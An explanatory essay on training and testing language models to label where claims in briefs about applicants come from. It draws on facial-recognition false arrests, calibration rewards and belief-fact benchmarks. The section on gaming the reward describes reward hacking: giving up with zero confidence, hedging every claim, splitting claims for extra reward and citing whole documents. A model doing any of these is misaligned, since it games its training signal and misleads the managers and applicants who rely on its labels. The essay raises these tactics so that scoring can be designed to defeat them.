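Even if the first reader ignores a label, it can help an auditor, an appeal judge or the person described. The Washington Post could count arrests that rested on AI matches alone only because some departments had kept detailed records of where their leads came from. Its 2024 article *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in which police had used the software. According to the passage Biometric Update quotes, authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, which denied them the chance to contest the match.

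Dillon's lawyers can challenge the "93% match" because the warrant application included the phrase. If the officer had written only that police had identified Dillon, his lawyers might never have learned about the score. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court relied partly on his ability to deny or explain the information behind his score, which came from public records and his own answers. That ability helped protect him against wrong inputs, but it gave him no way to challenge how the secret formula weighed them. Bennett likewise needs the labels to know what she can contest.

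Labels also make stricter rules possible. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man arrested after a false match, Detroit police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law. These rules don't depend on how an officer responds to a warning, but a supervisor can enforce them only if the file shows which lead came from software. A hospital could similarly refuse to accept a rejection whose only stated reason is a statistical inference. Managers might then invent other reasons, so the hospital would occasionally have to compare rejections with the scores.

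An organisation may use the label mainly to protect itself. A vendor that prints "for guidance only" under every score can blame the manager for relying on the score, and the manager can blame the vendor for producing it. The label helps Bennett only if she can see it and someone has to answer her objection. She should also see it early. Kimberlee Williams lost her job because of her arrest, and dropping the charges didn't restore the six months she had spent in jail. Police can't usually show a suspect the warrant application before making an arrest, but a hospital can easily show Bennett her brief before it rejects her.

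## Training and testing a model to label its claims

Showing Bennett her brief helps only if its labels are right. Ordinary code can label the licence and the employment gap, but a language model has to label whatever it takes from reference letters and interview notes. A vendor can train a model to do this better, but the training requires thousands of examples whose correct labels are known. Real personnel files rarely supply them, because nobody can say for certain where every sentence in an old file came from.

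### Case files about people who don't exist

The vendor can invent the people instead. A program first lists facts about a fictional applicant, recording who knows each fact, how they know it and which document will mention it. It then uses the list to generate a CV, a register entry, two letters and a model score. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a penalty for miscalibrated confidence requires known right answers, which open-ended text usually lacks. With invented files, the vendor has these answers because it knows the correct label for each listed claim before any model writes a brief.

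In the training set, the truth of a claim should vary independently of its label. Some register entries should be wrong because a fictional clerk mistyped them, and some unsourced rumours should be true. Otherwise the model may learn to label whatever sounds plausible as verified.

The most useful files come in pairs that differ in one document. Take the sentence "She holds an active pharmacist's licence" in five versions of one applicant's file:

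| What the file contains | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Today's register entry, with her licence number | Verified record |
| No register entry, but her CV mentions the licence | Reported claim |
| A register entry from 14 months ago | Record, out of date |
| A namesake's register entry, and her CV | Reported claim |
| Nothing about a licence | Unsupported claim |

The sentence can stay the same in all five versions, so its wording gives no clue to the label. A model that has only learned that sentences about licences are usually verified will get one label right and one wrong in each pair made from the first two versions. It will score 50 percent on single claims but get no complete pair right, so the vendor should count complete pairs. The set also needs pairs in which the missing document is irrelevant, such as a parking permit, and the label should stay the same. Without them, a model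 could learn to downgrade a claim whenever any document is missing.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a similar task. They used questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs, and removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs before asking the question. The model had to adjust its confidence to account for the missing evidence. A labelling model would also have to identify what kind of evidence remained.

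Al Ameen used planted facts to find where software loses information. If a fact stated plainly in a document never reaches the answer, the program may have failed to extract it or extracted it without using it. A recruiting vendor needs to know which, because more training in labelling won't help when the search step fails to find a letter. Al Ameen also kept related entities, such as a firm and its rival or a person and their household, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Applicants who share a name should also stay together, or a model could pass an identity test by remembering one of them from training.

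Invented files are easier for a model than real ones. Al Ameen wrote the planted documents knowing the correct answers, and treats the results as an upper limit on performance with plainly stated facts. A real former employer is more likely to write something ambiguous, such as "we parted on good terms, all things considered". People should therefore write some of the fictional letters without seeing the list of labels, and the final test should include real files from applicants who have agreed to it.

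### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised training, the model receives a file and a claim and assigns a probability to each possible label. Training adjusts the model to make the correct label more probable. The usual penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct label. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so the penalty for a confident mistake is about twenty times the penalty for a confident correct answer. The same sentence appears with different labels, so the model can't keep the penalty low by relying on wording alone.

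Training on written examples teaches the definitions and the format well, but it can damage other abilities. Before a training run on mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, which a larger model had written. After the run, the model's calibration error on other subjects was 0.18, compared with 0.25 without the examples, but its accuracy was 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent without the examples and 47.8 percent for the original model. They suspect that the examples made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier. A vendor that trains a model on invented cases about pharmacists should therefore check that it can still read a police report or a hospital chart.

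Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes and labels whole briefs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can then learn from mistakes in its own briefs, which ready-made examples can't cover in advance. The outcome depends heavily on the scoring rule.

### Why scoring accuracy alone rewards guessing

The obvious grading rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade this way.

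OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a set of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than the other model, although it was wrong almost three times as often. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the other model −4.

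Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty to match the confidence the test designer wants. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 9 therefore makes it worthwhile to answer only above 90 percent confidence. They would state the penalty in the question, as some exams do, so that one model can be bold when guessing is harmless and careful when it isn't.

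A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how much the scoring matters. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each answered 4,326 questions. The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy scores, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

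The same problem affects labels. Suppose the model thinks there is a 55 percent chance that a claim rests on a verified record and a 45 percent chance that it doesn't. If every correct label earns one point, "verified" is the better bet, although the manager would be badly misled nearly half the time. The vendor can add a penalty of K points for every false "verified". The label then pays only when

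p − K·(1 − p) > 1 − p,

where p is the chance that "verified" is correct. With K = 8, the model should use the label only above 90 percent. That costs some correct "verified" labels, but a manager can look up a licence again, and may never learn that a rumour was mislabelled.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

A penalty discourages rash labels but doesn't teach the model to report how sure it is. Damani and colleagues ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and calculate the reward as

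R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A correct answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90 percent earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10 percent earns −0.01.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p·(1 − q)² − (1 − p)·q².

The slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward therefore peaks when q equals p, where it is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The formula rewards both accuracy and calibration, at least for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right and trains long enough.

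The results were very good on familiar questions and mediocre on others. Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On HotpotQA questions, training with the combined reward produced a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1 against 63.0 percent). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained for correctness alone. A recruiter would still find percentages that are off by 21 points on average hard to use. A vendor should expect calibration to worsen similarly when its model moves from invented files to a hospital's real ones.

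The reward mattered more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

On unfamiliar questions, this model could still give high confidence to several answers when only one can be true. In Bennett's case, it could put the chance that the convicted woman is Bennett at 70 percent and the chance that she is one of Bennett's namesakes at 60 percent. A vendor can catch this by asking it about each of the four women and checking that the percentages add up to no more than 100.

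Later studies support the reward but find that it can reduce accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) used it to train three small models on mathematics. One, a version of Llama, reached 52.1 percent accuracy on mathematics, compared with 59.5 percent after training for correctness alone. Their method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. When the answer is right, it penalises a gap between the model's confidence in its answer and in its reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. On other subjects, it lowered the Llama model's calibration error from 0.28 to 0.19, and the other two models improved by 4 or 5 points. These gains are modest and may not carry over to much larger models.

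When a model is trained to label its claims, z should record whether the label is correct, not whether the claim is true. A model can be 95 percent sure that "left after a conflict" is unsupported, so that figure should go in the tag. Beside the sentence, it could be misread as 95 percent confidence that the person left after a conflict.

The vendor can also keep the extra penalty K for a false "verified". Because K doesn't depend on q, the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly, and with K = 8 the threshold is still 90 percent. When "verified" has a 70 percent chance of being correct, the model will choose the cautious label and report only 30 percent confidence in it. A cautious rule should produce this result, even though it looks odd. Damani and colleagues didn't test this addition, so a vendor would have to test it.

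### How a model can game the reward

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a great deal. If the vendor rewarded calibration alone, the model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state zero confidence and get a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this really happens. They trained a small model on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs and measured its accuracy:

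| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (Damani) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the best expected reward from p² to p·(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then does better by giving up, and in some cases it answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. The damage was greatest on hard questions, so an average could hide it. The results also varied by subject. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a vendor can't rely on a single trial run.

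Tan and colleagues also give conditions for rewards that can't be gamed this way, and describe a family of them that favour either overconfidence or underconfidence. One that favours underconfidence deducts 3.6 points for a wrong answer at 99 percent confidence, compared with 0.98 under Damani's reward. It might suit "verified" labels, but on one set of mathematics problems it cut accuracy on easy questions from 53 to 33 percent.

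A labelling model can exploit the scoring in other ways, the simplest of which is to hedge every claim. If the vendor only penalizes false "verified" labels, a model that never uses the label gets a perfect score but is useless. The vendor should also reward the share of genuine verified records that receive the label. It can test the scoring with a dummy program that hedges every claim, a control Cochinescu also used, because a high score for that program would show that the scoring is wrong.

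A model could also leave out hard claims, or split an easy one into "she is a pharmacist", "she has a licence" and "the licence is active" and be rewarded three times. Scoring the facts on the original list instead of the sentences in the brief fixes both problems, because each fact counts once and leaving out a required one counts as a failure.

Loose citation is harder to prevent. If any citation earns a reward, the model can cite the whole CV for every sentence. In an invented file, the vendor knows which passage supports which claim, so ordinary code can check each citation and deduct points for irrelevant passages. The vendor has no such record for real files, and if another language model judges the citations, training may only teach the first model what its judge accepts. People should check a sample of the citations, and the vendor should keep their verdicts out of the training data.

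The vendor can also change a source and check whether the brief changes to match. If the date in Harlow's letter is changed from March to May, a sentence that depends on the letter should change too. Ozturk and Aydiner report such a test, in which the answer matched the altered source in all five cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that ignored a third of such changes would still pass all five about 13 percent of the time. Ozturk and Aydiner also didn't complete the full protocol.

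### What a benchmark on beliefs and facts shows

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether models can distinguish facts, beliefs and knowledge. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* summarises the published study, which tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. The newest models were more than 90 percent reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but had trouble with sentences that began "I believe that".

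*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) extended one of the tasks to ten openly available models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Each question has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" Half of the 1,000 statements used as X were false, but the correct answer is always yes because the speaker has just stated the belief.

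Whether X was true often misled the models. With "I believe", they were 28 points more accurate when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain", but with "I seriously doubt" they were 14 points less accurate when X was true. A single score for how well models separate belief from fact would hide these differences.

Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to the models checking whether X is true when asked whether the speaker believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43 percent mainly checked the fact. When X was false, those answers were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48 to 81 percent for "believe" and three similar expressions, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 percent. So the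 models can do the task, although some of the improvement may have come from a stronger tendency to say yes, which is always correct here.

A labelling model could make the same mistake. "Her CV lists Harlow Pharmacy from 2019 to 2023" remains a correct report of the CV even if payroll files show she left in 2022. A model that checks the dates first might delete the sentence or mark it as false, and the manager would never learn that the dates in the CV and the payroll files conflict. The vendor should therefore have the model record who said what in one step and look for contradictions in another. The invented files should also contain many false statements whose correct label is "reported claim".

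But KaBLE's results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in briefs about applicants. A model's training may already cover whether KaBLE's statements are true, but it won't cover whether Bennett worked at Harlow. Nguyen and Salim tested only what speakers say about their own beliefs, in a single exchange, and didn't include the leading closed models. Models may do better with third parties' beliefs. On the leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine*, older models scored 80.7 percent on those and 54.4 percent on the speaker's own. KaBLE's belief questions also don't involve namesakes, expired records or predictions from other people's data, so a model could answer them all correctly and still label a stranger's conviction as Bennett's.

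### The false "verified" rate

A test for labels can start with 200 claims from invented files the model has never seen. Half rest on verified records and half are statistical inferences. Suppose the model labels them like this:

| Correct label | Labelled "verified" | Labelled "inference" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified record | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inference | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 107 | 93 | 200 |

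The software labelled 183 of the 200 claims correctly, so the vendor can advertise an accuracy of 91.5 percent. But a manager, who doesn't see the correct labels, needs to know how far to trust a "verified" mark. The software marked 107 claims "verified", and 12 of those marks (11.2 percent) were false. The vendor should report that percentage separately. A false mark means that the software labelled a guess as verified, though the claim itself may still be true.

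The rate could fall to zero if the model stopped using the mark, so it should be reported with the share of verified records that received the mark, here 95 percent. Both errors can hurt Bennett. If the software marks her licence as an inference, a hurried manager may prefer an applicant whose licence looks certain.

The false "verified" rate depends on a base rate, as the precision of the "likely to leave" flag does. Here the base rate is the share of claims that rest on verified records. If the model keeps the same error rates, about 3 percent of its "verified" marks would be false in a hospital chart where that share is 80 percent, and 34 percent in a police intelligence file where it is 20 percent. The same model could be acceptable for the chart but dangerous for the police file, so a vendor that sells to hospitals, lenders, recruiters and police should publish a separate rate for each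 type of customer, measured on a realistic mix of claims.

Results should also be separate for different groups of people. Here is one way the 200 claims could divide between applicants with rare names and applicants with common ones:

| Applicants | Accuracy | "Verified" marks | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare names | 96% | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| Common names | 87% | 57 | 10 (18%) |
| All | 91.5% | 107 | 12 (11%) |

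Some ethnic groups share a small number of surnames, so a model that makes more errors on common names can also make more errors about people in those groups. The vendor should report results by ethnicity, sex and age as well as by how common the name is, because the results by name may help explain differences between groups.

Two hundred claims are too few to estimate the rate of false "verified" marks for each group. Even across the whole test, 12 false marks out of 107 are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 19 percent. To estimate a rate near 11 percent to within 3 points, the vendor needs roughly 425 "verified" marks per group, or 8,500 marks for five groups in each of four sectors. A program can easily produce invented files on that scale, but someone has to trace every claim in real files by hand, so a vendor may manage to test only the largest groups on real files.

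An average also gives every false mark the same weight. Bennett could lose the job if the prediction that she will leave is wrongly marked as verified, but she probably wouldn't lose it over the same mistake about her preferred shift. The vendor should list the false marks that could lead to a rejection, an arrest or the wrong treatment, even if there are only a few.

### Tests that change the file

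A model can do well on a fixed set of claims by recognising typical wording, so the vendor also needs tests that change something and watch the label. Some have working relatives, while others are proposals:

| Test | What should happen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the supporting record | The label drops | Damani and colleagues removed evidence, but measured confidence; the version for labels is a proposal |
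| Alter the source | The claim changes with it | Ozturk and Aydiner report five cases |
| Swap in a namesake's record | "Verified" disappears | Proposal |
| Change only the applicant's name | The label stays the same | Proposal |
| Summarise the brief repeatedly | Each claim keeps its label | Proposal; related studies followed hedges |
| Recover the evidence after a software update | The original source is still there | Ozturk and Aydiner propose it but haven't run it |
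| Give the briefs to recruiters | Decisions improve | Proposal; related trials tested other warnings |

In the deletion test, the vendor takes claims the model has correctly marked as verified, removes the record behind each one and reruns the model. If 30 of 100 claims keep the mark, the model is basing those 30 labels on something other than the evidence. The vendor should also test removing an irrelevant page from the same files, because a model that drops its labels after any change would otherwise pass.

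Tests need both identity swaps that should change a label and swaps that should not. Replacing Bennett's register entry with one that has her name but another licence number should remove the mark. Changing "Laura Bennett" throughout the file to a name typical of another ethnic group should leave every label the same, as long as the new name is about equally common. If labels do change, the vendor has found unequal treatment that no difference in the evidence can explain. Testoni and Calixto's experiment with sentences about patients' sexuality used much the same method, but it measured answers and confidence rather than labels.

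To test repeated summaries, the vendor compares each claim's label before and after every rewrite. If a label has a 95 percent chance of surviving one rewrite, and the losses are independent, it has a 77 percent chance of surviving five. The vendor needs to count lost and gained "verified" marks separately, because a lost mark is a nuisance but a gained one is much worse. Belem and colleagues' repeated paraphrases and Liu and colleagues' planted diagnoses show how to run such a test, although both studies tracked the wording of uncertainty instead of labels for the kind of support.

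A model that passes every automated test may still not improve anyone's decisions, and only a trial with real recruiters can show whether it does. A vendor can repeat the automated tests overnight whenever it changes the model, but a trial could take months, and the hospital may well be using a newer model by the time it ends. The results would still be useful if the labels look the same and the newer model's false "verified" rate is no higher, both for people with common names and for everyone else.
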